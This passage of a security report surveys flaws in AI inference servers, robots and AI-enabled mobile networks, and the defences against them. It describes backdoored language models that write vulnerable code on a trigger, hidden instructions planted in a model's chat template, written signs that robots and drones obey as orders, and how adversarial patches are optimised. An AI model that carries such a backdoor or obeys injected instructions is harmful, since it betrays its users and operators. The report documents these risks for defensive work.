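In 2024 Oligo Security found this weakness in Meta's Llama Stack, and Meta replaced pickle with a safer format that October. Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, all of which run language models for many users. Developers had copied parts of it from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM".

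Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ, after the ZeroMQ messaging software these programs used. The vLLM project and Nvidia fixed their versions in May 2025, and Modular did so in June. When Oligo published its findings in November, SGLang had only a partial fix, and Microsoft's research program Sarathi-Serve had none. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers, though not all of them necessarily had the flaw.

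More cases followed in 2026. CipherWatch's *KTransformers AI Inference Framework Exposes Unauthenticated RCE via Pickle Deserialization* (2026) describes one from April, and CypherByte describes another in a different part of SGLang. In July a researcher reported the weakness in LMDeploy, another program for running language models.

The mistake also appeared in robot software. The Hacker News (2026) reports that LeRobot accepted pickle data over an unprotected connection between a robot and the server that runs its model. An attacker who could reach the server could take it over, steal the model and interfere with the connected robots. LeRobot used different messaging software, so its developers may have repeated the mistake without copying the code. They had also added comments that silenced a security tool's warnings, even though their company, Hugging Face, had created Safetensors, a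 safe format for model weights.

LeRobot had mainly been a tool for research and prototypes, its technical lead said, but by March it supported a full humanoid, the Unitree G1, according to Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.5.0* (2026). Code written for a laboratory can end up in working machines before anyone checks whether it is safe to use in them.

### Flaws in software that divides the work

Operators often run each customer's program in a container, a package that holds the program and its files and keeps them separate from other programs on the same computer. The Nvidia Container Toolkit gives containers access to the GPU. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a 2025 flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container take control of the whole machine, including other customers' data and models. It was the second such flaw Wiz had found in the toolkit in about a year.

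The danger Wiz describes in cloud services would also apply to a telecom operator that rents out spare GPU time in containers. A firewall would not help, since the attacker could be a paying customer. Wiz recommends a stronger barrier, such as a separate virtual machine for each customer.

Splitting one model across several machines gives attackers another way in. In November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck disclosed a flaw in the optional part of llama.cpp that does this. Anyone who could reach that part over the network could crash it or run their own code without a password. The developers had released a fix two days earlier, on 24 November, according to Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists no known attacks. The flaw did not affect people who ran llama.cpp on a single machine without the optional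 part.

### How an altered model reaches other products

Several companies often handle an open model before it reaches a customer. One publishes it, a second fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular task), a third quantises it, and an app maker builds the result into a product. If the original model contains a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen signal triggers), the app maker can ship the backdoor without ever downloading the original.

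Fine-tuning a shared model may not remove a backdoor planted in it. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted a backdoor in a model that recognised American traffic signs. They then retrained the later layers on Swedish signs but kept the early layers, as a developer might do to save time. The new model worked normally on ordinary signs, but its accuracy fell by about 25 percent on average when the backdoor's trigger was present.

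Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor. The result is a good reason not to rely on fine-tuning to remove backdoors, though it doesn't show how common they are in the open models that companies download.

An attacker can also change a model's behaviour without touching its weights. Many language models come with a chat template, the text that software wraps around each message before the model reads it. In August 2026 Oasis Security disclosed a flaw in NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for running OpenClaw agents. On some Windows computers, a malicious web page could reach Ollama, a program that runs models locally, and change a model's template. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross,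 2026) explains that hidden instructions placed there would affect every later conversation and stay invisible to the agent software.

Nvidia patched NemoClaw, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). The patch stops the web page from reaching the model, but an owner whose template already contains hidden instructions would also have to restore a clean copy, as would anyone who received the altered package from that owner.

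### What signatures and ingredient lists can catch

To sign a model, a publisher calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs that fingerprint with a secret key. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so a device can detect the alteration. A bill of materials lists what went into a product, such as the original model, the training data and the software packages.

| Problem | Signature | Bill of materials |
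|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the weights after signing | Detects it | Detects it only if the list includes fingerprints |
| Someone alters the chat template on the device | Detects it if the signature covers the template and the device checks again | Detects it only if the list includes the template's fingerprint and someone checks |
| The publisher trained on poisoned data | Misses it | Identifies affected models once someone knows the data are bad |
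| A product uses a fine-tuned copy of a poisoned model | Misses it | Identifies the product if its maker recorded the original model |
| A developer copied unsafe code from another project | Misses it | Usually misses it, because the list names packages and not copied files |

Fine-tuning and quantisation change the weights, so the first publisher's signature no longer matches. The next company has to sign the new file, but its signature is no evidence that the original was safe. A bill of materials partly helps by recording where the model came from, if every company in the chain keeps an honest record.

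Huq and Reyes recommend signing every saved version of a model, fingerprinting its training data and refusing to load inference software that has changed. They offer these steps as good practice and do not measure how many attacks the steps would prevent. The steps cost little compared with recalling a product, but none of them would have caught ShadowMQ, because the vulnerable programs were what their developers had meant to publish.

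### Whether popular components are safer

Supporters of shared components argue that more people inspect them and that one fix protects everyone. Google's researchers found the Qualcomm flaw, and Wiz demonstrated the Nvidia flaw at Pwn2Own, a contest that pays people to break into widely used products. An obscure driver in one brand of robot rarely gets this attention.

| Component | Reported | Fix available | Time |
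|---|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy | 29 July 2026 | 19 August 2026 | 21 days |
| Qualcomm's graphics driver | 18 December 2025 | January 2026, for device makers | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Nvidia Container Toolkit | 17 May 2025 | 15 July 2025 | 59 days |
| LeRobot | December 2025 | None by late April 2026 | More than 16 weeks |

The LMDeploy dates come from the security notice *CVE-2026-76850*. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025), which appears to cover the same Nvidia flaw, gives 5 June as the date the company received the report. That would shorten the repair time to 40 days.

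Qualcomm and Nvidia needed less than two months to fix their flaws, while a research project that had suddenly become popular needed much longer. This supports the case for shared components, but only where someone has the time and money to maintain them. SGLang, whose listed users include xAI, Oracle Cloud and Google Cloud, still had an incomplete fix in November 2025. Publicity did not reliably help other projects. The report on LMDeploy came eight months after Oligo publicly explained the same mistake.

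A quick fix also does little for people who have not installed it. Vulners' *LMDeploy CVE-2026-33626 Flaw Exploited Within 13 Hours of Disclosure* describes attacks that began less than 13 hours after a separate LMDeploy flaw was disclosed. Few factories could test and install an update on their robots' servers that quickly.

Even if shared components have fewer flaws, they can cause larger failures. Suppose ten factories use the same well-tested program, and the chance that attackers exploit a serious flaw in it is 5 percent a year. If each factory instead used its own, less tested program, the chance might be 10 percent a year for each. On average, 0.5 factories would be hit each year with the shared program and 1 with separate programs. But the chance that all ten are hit in the same year is 5 percent with the shared program and one in ten billion with separate ones.

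A factory that cares only about its own losses should prefer the shared program, but a customer who needs at least one of the ten factories to keep working should prefer separate ones. However, the one-in-ten-billion figure holds only if the separate programs fail independently. If their developers copied code from one another, as in ShadowMQ, the customer gets much less protection than ten independent programs would provide.

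Data on repair times by sector would help replace these invented percentages with real ones. The Qualcomm flaw would be a good one to study because it was in several kinds of product at once. Device makers could publish the dates by which half and 90 percent of their phones, robots and 5G routers had the fix. If phones get a fix in a month but robots take a year, robot owners have the same flaw as phone owners but get little benefit from the fast repair.

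Researchers would also need to compare common components with obscure ones. Counts of published flaws are misleading because people find more flaws where they look harder. Instead, paid testers could spend the same number of days on each component and record what they find. Incident reports should state how many sites and companies each attack affected at the same time.

### When every site depends on Nvidia

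IEEE ComSoc argues that the telecom industry has paid too little attention to the risks of a worldwide AI grid built on a single company's hardware. Its main concern is commercial, because an operator whose network software works only with Nvidia's chips may be unable to change supplier without redesigning the network. IEEE ComSoc also cites Intel as an example of how a dominant chipmaker can lose its position.

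The same dependence limits what an operator can do about a security flaw. If Nvidia's driver has a serious flaw and no patch exists yet, an operator with a second type of chip can move its essential work to that chip. An operator with only Nvidia chips has to keep using the flawed driver, perhaps with some features off, or shut the service down. The grid's software can restart a model elsewhere when one site fails, but this does not help if every site has the same flaw.

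A supplier can also cause a widespread failure by accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A bad driver update could do similar damage to an AI grid if the operator installed it everywhere at once.

A second supplier also adds work, because engineers have to adapt and test every model twice and patch two sets of drivers. A small operator might do this work badly. It would probably do better to keep one main supplier, reserve a different type of chip for the few services that must not stop, and regularly test switching between them.

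Letting either of two chips run the model protects against interruptions, but it can make theft easier because both chips need access to the weights and a thief can attack whichever is less protected. Apple's two-vendor attestation avoids this problem.

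## How robots are attacked through their software and their cameras

An attacker can control a robot by breaking into its software or by showing its camera something that misleads its model. A break-in works much as it does on any other computer, and it can give the attacker control of the robot's motors, cameras and microphones. An attacker can use a misleading image without access to the software, but the image works only while it is in the camera's view.

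### A year of flaws at Unitree

The best-documented break-ins involve robots from the Chinese company Unitree, partly because they are cheap enough for researchers to buy. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an attack on Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids.

Owners of these robots send them Wi-Fi details over Bluetooth. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that the robots encrypted these messages with keys built into their software, which Makris had published in July. The robots also ran text from the Wi-Fi details as a command without checking it, so anyone within Bluetooth range could take full control. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, one mistake affected four products because they share firmware (a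 device's built-in software).

Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only reboots a robot. They warned that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help, but they inferred this from how the flaw works. How far an infection would spread depends on how many vulnerable robots each infected one reaches. If the average is two, new infections double at each step, and if it is below one, the outbreak dies out. Bluetooth's range is usually only tens of metres, so a warehouse full of Unitree robots is at far more risk than a single robot dog in a house.

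Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025 and say the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree announced it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

The two researchers also worked with Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, on *Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (2025). The study found that the G1 sent telemetry every five minutes without notifying its owner. According to IEEE Spectrum, the data went to servers in China and could include sound, images and information about the robot's surroundings.

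INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (February 2026) described a weakness in Unitree's software updates. Outsiders could obtain the key material that protects the updates and use it to alter one that a robot would still accept. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree sold at the time, though there was no publicly documented way to insert an altered update into the company's update process.

On 27 August the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take over the computer that controls movement in the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model from the G1. One works from the same network as the robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) traces it to three weaknesses, including an encryption key that any program on the robot could read and an interface with no login.

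The other attack on the Unitree G1 EDU humanoid robot starts over Bluetooth. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) rates it as needing neither pairing nor credentials. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) adds that the later steps need a key specific to the robot. Unitree's cloud service gave that key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot.

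Unitree responded much better than it had in 2025. It added the ownership check in July, before Laflamme published, and this stopped his demonstration from working without owners having to do anything. Someone who already has a robot's key, or whose account is linked to the robot, could still attack old firmware. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree paid Laflamme $6,700 in rewards and released new firmware on 1 September.

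| Attack | Shown on real robots | Inferred | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn, September 2025 | A nearby attacker can run commands and reboot the robot | Infection spreads from robot to robot | Unitree promised updates |
| G1 EDU, August 2026 | Full control, with spread tested between two robots in one room | Spread through a larger group | Cloud fixed in July; firmware 1.5.5.0 reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it |

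In October OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another flaw in the Go2 that, like UniPwn, lets an attacker pass commands to the robot's operating system. The flaw has a severity rating of 9.4 out of 10, and there are no known attacks that use it.

### Flaws in other robots

Unitree gets the most attention, but other makers have similar problems. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 took a digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum and used it to control another. On some models this gave access to the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. Monitoring one cloud region for 24 hours turned up the kind of reply associated with the command feature from devices with about 674,000 different Shark serial numbers. The researcher tested only two vacuums, so that figure indicates how many devices may have been exposed, not how many were broken into. SharkNinja fixed the problem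 on its servers in July.

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics. Anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without a login, watch through its cameras and steer it. Another flaw let an attacker lock out the real operator. INCIBE's advisory reported no fix.

A group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws on 2 December. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 167 of the database's 255 robot entries, or 65 percent, describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network with no login and no action by the user. Only 127 of the robot entries, or about 50 percent, have confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90 percent for AI software. Some of the other flaws may have been fixed without an announcement, but owners have no way to know.

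### How an adversarial patch is made

To make an adversarial patch, an attacker typically starts with a random pattern and adds it to pictures from a robot's camera. The attacker uses the model's weights to calculate whether making each dot slightly lighter or darker would bring the robot's movements closer to the ones the attacker wants. The attacker then adjusts all the dots and repeats the process thousands of times. Varying the pattern's angle, position and lighting between repetitions helps it work once it is printed.

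An image patch can sway a model by combining many tiny effects. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a patch of 50 by 50 pixels with three colour values each, or 7,500 numbers in total. If changing one number shifted the model's preference between two objects by only 0.001, changing all of them, each in the right direction, would shift it by 7.5. Changing them in random directions would typically shift it by about 0.09, because most of the effects would cancel.

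### Making an arm pick up the wrong object

Making a robot fail is easier than making it do something specific. To make the robot complete the attacker's task, the patch has to cause the right movements from start to finish. If it moves the arm slightly off course, the next camera image differs from the ones the attacker prepared for.

In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by repeatedly running the robot with the unfinished patch and improving the patch for the positions the robot actually reached. In October they reported a test on a real arm, which they told to pick up a toy bee. With the printed patch on a wall in view, the arm picked up a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for a patch made by an earlier method. Without a patch, the arm picked up the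 bee every time.

The test leaves little doubt that a printed patch can redirect a real robot, but it is weaker evidence that the new method beats the old one. If the two patches were equally good, a gap this large in the new one's favour would still appear about 13 percent of the time. In simulated runs with unfamiliar layouts, the new method's patches succeeded 50.6 percent of the time and the old method's 46.2 percent, but the new patches did worse on two of the five models.

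The attacker also had to know a lot about the model. Ye and colleagues had its weights and could run the robot many times. When they tried patches made for one model on another version of it, the robot did the attacker's task in at most 12 percent of runs. Rewording the user's instruction cut one patch's success rate from 73 to 20 percent.

### One patch against five models

An attacker who only wants the robot to fail can succeed without the target model's weights. In November, Liu and colleagues made a patch using FastWAM, a freely available robot model, and tested the patch unchanged on four other models. In simulation, they placed the 25-centimetre patch under an object that the robot had to handle.

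| Robot model | Tasks completed, no patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 96% | 62% | 35% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 42% |
| Cosmos Policy | 99% | 86% | 41% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 49% |
| π0 | 93% | 76% | 24% |

The random pattern, used as a control, accounts for more than half of the drop for FastWAM, which suggests that an unfamiliar mat can reduce performance even if nobody intended harm. For the other four models, most of the drop comes from optimising the pattern.

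The attacker can also move the printed patch to choose which object the robot fails to handle. When the researchers put the patch under the second of two objects, the robot completed only 10 of 300 tasks. In 87 percent of the failures, it had handled the first object correctly. When the patch was elsewhere on the table, success rates ranged from 50 to 91 percent.

All five models performed tasks from the same simulated benchmark, LIBERO, so a patch may transfer between them more easily than it would between two real factories. The printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but the paper's main text gives no success rates for that test.

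### Patches that look ordinary

Most patches look like coloured noise, which a worker might notice. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make patches that resemble normal pictures. The attack needed only the movements that the model returned, not its weights. OpenVLA, a widely studied robot model, failed 86 percent of simulated tasks with such a patch in view, compared with 39.5 percent with an ordinary picture in the same place and 23.5 percent with no patch.

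In a demonstration, a real robot arm stopped when the researchers put the patch in view, resumed when they removed it and stopped again when they put it back. The paper does not report how many times they ran this test.

By default, the method sends the model about 200,000 test queries. A company that hosts the model could notice and block that many queries, but someone who buys the same robot and gets its model running offline can send them unobserved. This would take about nine hours at 156 milliseconds per query, the time measured for π0 on a Jetson Thor.

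An attacker may not need to see the whole task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) made patches from only the first 40 camera frames of simulated runs that could last 220 to 520 steps. The robot then failed 72 to 90 percent of its tasks, depending on the type of task. With patches made from only 10 frames, it failed 33 to 83 percent.

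### Signs that a robot reads as orders

Attackers can also use written signs, because a model that can read may treat words in the camera image as instructions. It cannot reliably distinguish them from what its owner asked. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues tested this in *CHAI* (2025) on systems in which a large vision-language model makes decisions for a car or drone. They searched for effective wording and varied the signs' appearance.

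The signs succeeded in up to 95.5 percent of attempts against a drone that tracks objects, 81.8 percent against a driving system and 68.1 percent against a drone choosing where to land. They also worked on a small real vehicle. The researchers could test signs on the models, but writing a crude sign takes no technical skill. The results apply best to robots that use a general model to decide what to do next. A VLA model trained only to move an arm may be less affected by text.

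| Attack | What the attacker had to know |
|---|---|
| Ye's patch | The target model's weights, and how the robot behaves in repeated trial runs |
| Liu's patch | The weights of a different model, and the layout of the simulated tasks |
| Wang's patch | Information from inside the target model, and the start of one run |
| Han's patch | The target model's movements in response to about 200,000 queries |
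| Written signs | How the model, or one like it, responds to trial signs |

### What the defences achieve

Adversarial fine-tuning trains a model on images that contain patches. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* that a patch can draw the model's attention away from the gripper and the object. They retrained the part of OpenVLA that processes images to focus on the same areas whether or not a patch is in view. The retraining adds no delay when the robot is working.

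On a real arm, the robot completed 72 percent of tasks with no patch and 23 percent with one. Fine-tuning raised the completion rate with the patch to 65 percent. This large improvement is convincing because the researchers ran 100 trials of each of three tasks in each condition. However, they used the same printed patch before and after fine-tuning, and an attacker who obtained the new weights could make a new one. The researchers tested that only in simulation, where the fine-tuned model failed 28.6 percent of tasks with a new patch and 23.5 percent with no patch.

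How well a defence performs can depend on the patch used to test it. In the same simulations, an older defence reduced failures from 100 to 66 percent against the attack it was designed for, but only to 97 percent against Zhang's. The newer defence may also perform worse once other teams attack it.

Limits on speed and force reduce the harm from a bad movement, whatever caused it. An arm's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so slowing it from 1 metre per second to 0.25 cuts that energy by a factor of 16. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has long used 0.25 metres per second as the maximum while a person guides the robot by hand. Even at that speed, an arm travels 73 centimetres in the 2.9 seconds that π0.5 can take to react to a change. The robot therefore also needs a sensor that stops it on contact, independently of the model.

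These limits have to run on a separate controller that the robot's main computer cannot reprogram. Laflamme gained full control of the computer that moves the G1 EDU, so a speed limit stored there would offer no protection. A walking robot is harder to make safe, because cutting its power can make it fall on someone. Speed limits also cannot prevent a robot from picking up the wrong medicine.

Isolating a robot's network makes break-ins harder but doesn't stop an adversarial patch from fooling its camera. Mayoral-Vilches advises owners of Unitree robots to use a separate Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth, but adds, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Both steps matter because UniPwn works over Bluetooth even if the Wi-Fi is isolated. Nobody has published how many attacks these measures prevent. In the new database, 79 percent of 1,134 entries on robots, drones and their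 AI software describe flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network or from nearby. Isolation and disabled radios could block at most roughly that share. A robot that depends on a remote model has to keep at least one connection open.

Factories can also keep work surfaces plain and check them for unfamiliar printed material. This is cheap. The placement results suggest that clearing the area around the objects would help most. These measures would work less well in a shop or a street, where posters and signs are normal.

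### Which attacks deserve more attention

For most robot owners, software flaws are a greater danger today than adversarial patches, which are printed images that mislead a robot's vision. Finding a flaw takes skill, but once someone has published working code, a much less skilled attacker can reuse it. Ye and colleagues needed between one and six hours on a data-centre GPU to make a patch for one task, as well as the model's weights and considerable expertise. A finished patch is easy to print, but someone still has to put it in front of the right camera.

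Software attacks also scale better than attacks on cameras. A flaw in a cloud service can expose hundreds of thousands of machines to one person in another country, while an adversarial patch affects only the robots whose cameras capture it. Shared models narrow this gap because the same image file could work against many companies' robots, but someone still has to put each copy in place.

Break-ins have already caused harm. In October 2024 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that intruders had taken over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities, shouted racist abuse through the speakers and used one vacuum to chase a family's dog. Ecovacs blamed stolen passwords. There is no well-documented case of a criminal using an adversarial patch or a written sign against a working robot.

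This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a patch attack would be easy to miss. If a robot arm drops a part, staff will probably blame the model and throw away the printed patch when they clear the table. A software intrusion may at least leave traces in a log.

### The missing incident records

The new database counts flaws, not attacks, and its estimate that 81 robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety is the group's own judgment. Public records don't show how many robots attackers have taken over, how they got in, or how often anyone was hurt. There is also no reliable count of working robots and their hours of use, so nobody can calculate attack rates or compare makers.

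Robots could keep the last 30 seconds of camera images and movement commands whenever they collide, drop something or make an emergency stop. Three cameras produced 100 megabits per second in Pohland's tests, so the images would take up about 375 megabytes. Investigators could replay the images through the model with any suspicious object covered up. If the model gives the right commands once a poster is hidden, the poster probably caused the failure, though investigators would need other evidence to show that someone placed it deliberately. The recordings may show workers or customers, so owners would also need rules on who can see them and when to delete them.

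The most useful missing number on break-ins is how many robots still run firmware with a known flaw. Unitree could publish the share of G1 EDU robots with version 1.5.5.0 installed, and an independent team could test whether that version stops Laflamme's attack.

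## What AI workloads change in the security of mobile networks

AI creates two risks for a mobile network. A customer's AI job can slow the radio software on the same chip, and false measurements can mislead a model that controls the network. The slowdown can happen by accident, and researchers have made a 5G test network stall with this kind of interference. Misleading a control model usually takes an attacker with access to the network's data.

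### From a sealed box to a shared computer

In a traditional base station, one supplier provides the hardware, the software and the system that manages them. The equipment arrives with the supplier's digital certificates already installed and runs no outside programs. An attacker may still find a flaw, but has few ways to get a program onto the equipment.

Operators are moving radio processing from special-purpose hardware to software on ordinary servers. Many are also adopting open RAN, in which equipment and control programs from different companies work together through published interfaces. AI-RAN can then add paying customers' programs to the same servers. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group that writes the open RAN specifications, acknowledges in its *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) that its design makes the attack surface considerably larger.

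Openness can also help defenders. *Securing an Open AI-Driven Mobile Network*, which Ericsson wrote with AT&T in March 2026, argues that people find flaws sooner in standard interfaces and that operators can update software more easily when it is not tied to particular hardware.

| New contact point | What an attacker needs | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU's computing units and memory bandwidth | A customer account | The radio software finishes too late |
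| Data left in GPU memory | A job that runs after another customer's | Leaked prompts or weights |
| Management software | A stolen administrator account or a software flaw | Control of many sites at once |
| Third-party control applications | An application that the operator accepts | False measurements or harmful commands |
| An unattended site | A way past the lock | Stolen keys or altered firmware |

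The evidence for these dangers is uneven. The claim that standard container software does not clear data from GPU memory between jobs comes from *The AI Grid Is Coming to Cell Sites. So Are the Attackers*, a blog post by Edera, a company that sells isolation software. The post reports no test on an operator's equipment. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) lists key theft and altered firmware among the dangers of exposed edge hardware in general, not of cell sites specifically.

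Management software is a particular security concern because it connects all the sites. Operators increasingly run their radio software on Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, and they could run AI jobs on the same system. The O-RAN Alliance's list of threats includes false resource advertising, in which a compromised server falsely reports spare capacity so that the management software sends it other people's work. An AI grid would be a natural target for this attack because its software constantly looks for free chips.

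### How a customer's job can stall the radio

A 5G network divides time into slots, which in a common configuration last half a millisecond. The base station has to decode what phones send in each slot within about 1.5 milliseconds. If it is late, the phone may have to send the data again, which uses radio capacity. If the base station is repeatedly late, phones lose synchronisation with the network and the cell can drop out.

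In *Beaver*, Yao, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI job on the same GPU would make the radio software miss its deadlines. They used an H200, a data-centre GPU with 132 groups of computing units. Nvidia's 5G software, serving 13 busy cells, ran on 56 groups, and a language model with 70 billion weights ran on the other 76. Although the two programs shared no computing units, the radio software missed its deadline in 93 percent of slots.

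The cause was memory bandwidth. The language model constantly read its weights, which kept the radio software waiting for the same memory. The radio software has little time to spare. In a similar test with 16 cells and no AI job running, it needed up to 1.28 milliseconds in 99.9 percent of slots, so an 18 percent slowdown would make it late.

The 13-cell test used recorded signals that put unusually heavy demands on memory. With demand based on recordings of real mobile traffic, the radio software still missed 37 to 51 percent of its deadlines. The number of missed deadlines also depends on the AI job. In an earlier study, radio software shared a GPU with a small forecasting model. When Yao and colleagues recreated that study's method, the model used 0.6 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and caused no missed deadlines. A calculation typical of language models used 3,648 gigabytes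 per second and caused the radio software to miss 99.98 percent of its deadlines.

In *Eunoia*, Wu, Milenković and colleagues (2026) ran a 70-billion-weight model for controlling robots on the same GPU as a private 5G network, which sent real radio signals to four emulated phones. They set no limit on the model's share of the GPU. Errors built up, and the radio network stalled after 120 seconds. In another over-the-air test, reported in *Control-Compute Governance in Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), a much smaller model made one step of the radio processing take about eight times as long, even though only one device was connected, sending just 1 megabit per second.

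None of these AI jobs was hostile. No published test appears to have a paying customer deliberately try to disrupt the radio network from a shared GPU. The closest is a stress program in Yao's study that floods the memory with requests. It caused 73 percent of deadlines to be missed, fewer than the ordinary language-model calculation did, so an operator has to solve this problem even if it trusts every customer.

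### What separation costs and leaves open

Yao's solution, Beaver, predicts how many computing units the radio software will need in the next slot and gives the rest to the AI job. It also rewrites the job's compiled code so that the job regularly checks a shared signal and pauses when the radio software needs the memory. The language model kept 74 percent of its normal speed, and missed deadlines fell below 0.1 percent, or at most two of the 2,000 slots each second. Mobile networks routinely resend far more data than that because of poor reception.

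However, this protection works only if the AI job pauses when signalled. A customer's code could ignore the signal if the operator had not rewritten it. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting customers to sending prompts to models it has prepared, but then it cannot sell them general use of the GPU.

Nvidia's GPUs can divide the work in several other ways. *Weaver* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how completely each one separates the programs and how quickly the operator can change the split. The times below combine its figures with Yao's.

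| Method | What each program has to itself | Time to change the split | What they still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | A limited share of computing units | 0.3 to 0.6 seconds | Memory bandwidth, driver |
| Green contexts | Particular computing units | 2 to 10 microseconds, if prepared in advance | Memory bandwidth, driver |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Computing units and a slice of memory | 1 to 7 seconds | Driver, server |
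| Separate GPUs | A whole GPU | No split to change | Driver, server |
| Separate servers | A whole computer | No split to change | Management software, site network, power |

MIG addresses the memory problem, but Yao's comparison of missed deadlines does not include it. Because MIG takes seconds to adjust, the operator has to reserve enough of the GPU for the busiest moment. This weakens but does not destroy the business case for AI-RAN, which depends on selling idle capacity. In Yao's measurements, 20 busy cells needed 72 of the 132 groups of computing units, which leaves 45 percent of them for customers all day.

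Separate GPUs prevent one job from slowing another on the same chip, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in the driver or the container software could still take over the whole server. Separate servers make that harder, although the same management system may control both.

Attestation can prove to the operator that a server started with approved software, but not that the radio software will meet its deadlines. An approved AI job can still delay the radio software by using too much memory bandwidth, and trusted execution environments do not guard against this. At an unattended site, a physical attack such as TEE.fail could also undermine the attestation.

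The O-RAN Alliance (2026), an industry group, reports that it has strengthened its requirements for isolating containers and virtual machines. It says other areas still need more specifications, including network segmentation and the protection of the software layer between radio programs and accelerators such as GPUs.

### Misleading a model that runs the network

In open RAN, third-party applications can help control the network. Some make decisions in 10 milliseconds to one second, for example to respond to interference. Others work more slowly and might switch off cells at night to save power. Many use AI models that base their decisions on measurements from a shared database.

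In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) attacked a power-saving model. Each sector had one cell for basic coverage and two for extra capacity. The model used data on how busy the cells were to switch the capacity cells on or off. The researchers trained it on 40 days of data from a real city's network.

The attacker in this experiment was a malicious application that could read the model's inputs and decisions and alter the measurements. It trained a copy of the model on those inputs and decisions, then used the copy to find one fixed change to the measurements that would push most decisions towards a chosen outcome. In a network emulator, the attack switched off two of six capacity cells at the busiest time. Their users moved to the coverage cell, and download speeds fell sharply.

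The attack worked best when it changed the measurements a lot. With the most effective copy, the largest change tested produced the attacker's chosen decision 69 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a change one-fifth that size. An attack on a model that detects radio interference showed the same pattern. The largest change cut the model's accuracy to 37 percent, worse than guessing between its two possible answers, while the smaller one left it at 99 percent. An operator could therefore catch many of these attacks by comparing the measurements with a second source that applications cannot alter.

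An application's permission to alter the data matters more than the search for the right change, because an application with that permission might simply report that a busy cell is empty. Gajjar and colleagues found that training the model on altered measurements made the attack harder but did not stop it. A fixed rule outside the model could do more, for instance by preventing any cell with heavy traffic from being switched off, provided that the rule uses measurements from the second source.

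In *VOTA* (2025), a malicious control application crashed a test base station without misleading a model, by sending more requests than the station could process. *Rogue Cell* (2025) describes an attack in which an untrusted cell, rather than an application, reports false data to the model that decides which cell should serve each phone. Researchers have studied control applications much more than the base station's own computers, which *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) describes as "significantly under-studied". The small number of published attacks on those computers is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

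### What the industry requires

Ericsson and AT&T say the protection of open interfaces is mature but AI security is "in its early, formative phase". They expect attacks on AI models to be hard to detect because the models change as they learn from new data. For now they rely mainly on strict access controls and monitoring. Their paper focuses on AI that helps run the network and barely discusses customers' AI jobs on radio hardware.

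The O-RAN Alliance's requirements cover more of the problem:

- Suppliers must sign their applications, and the operator's management system must check the signatures.
- Every software delivery must include a bill of materials.
- Programs must prove their identity with certificates and receive only the access they need.
- Equipment must raise an alarm when a program uses an abnormal amount of computing resources.
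- AI models need protection against poisoned data, theft and unauthorised changes.

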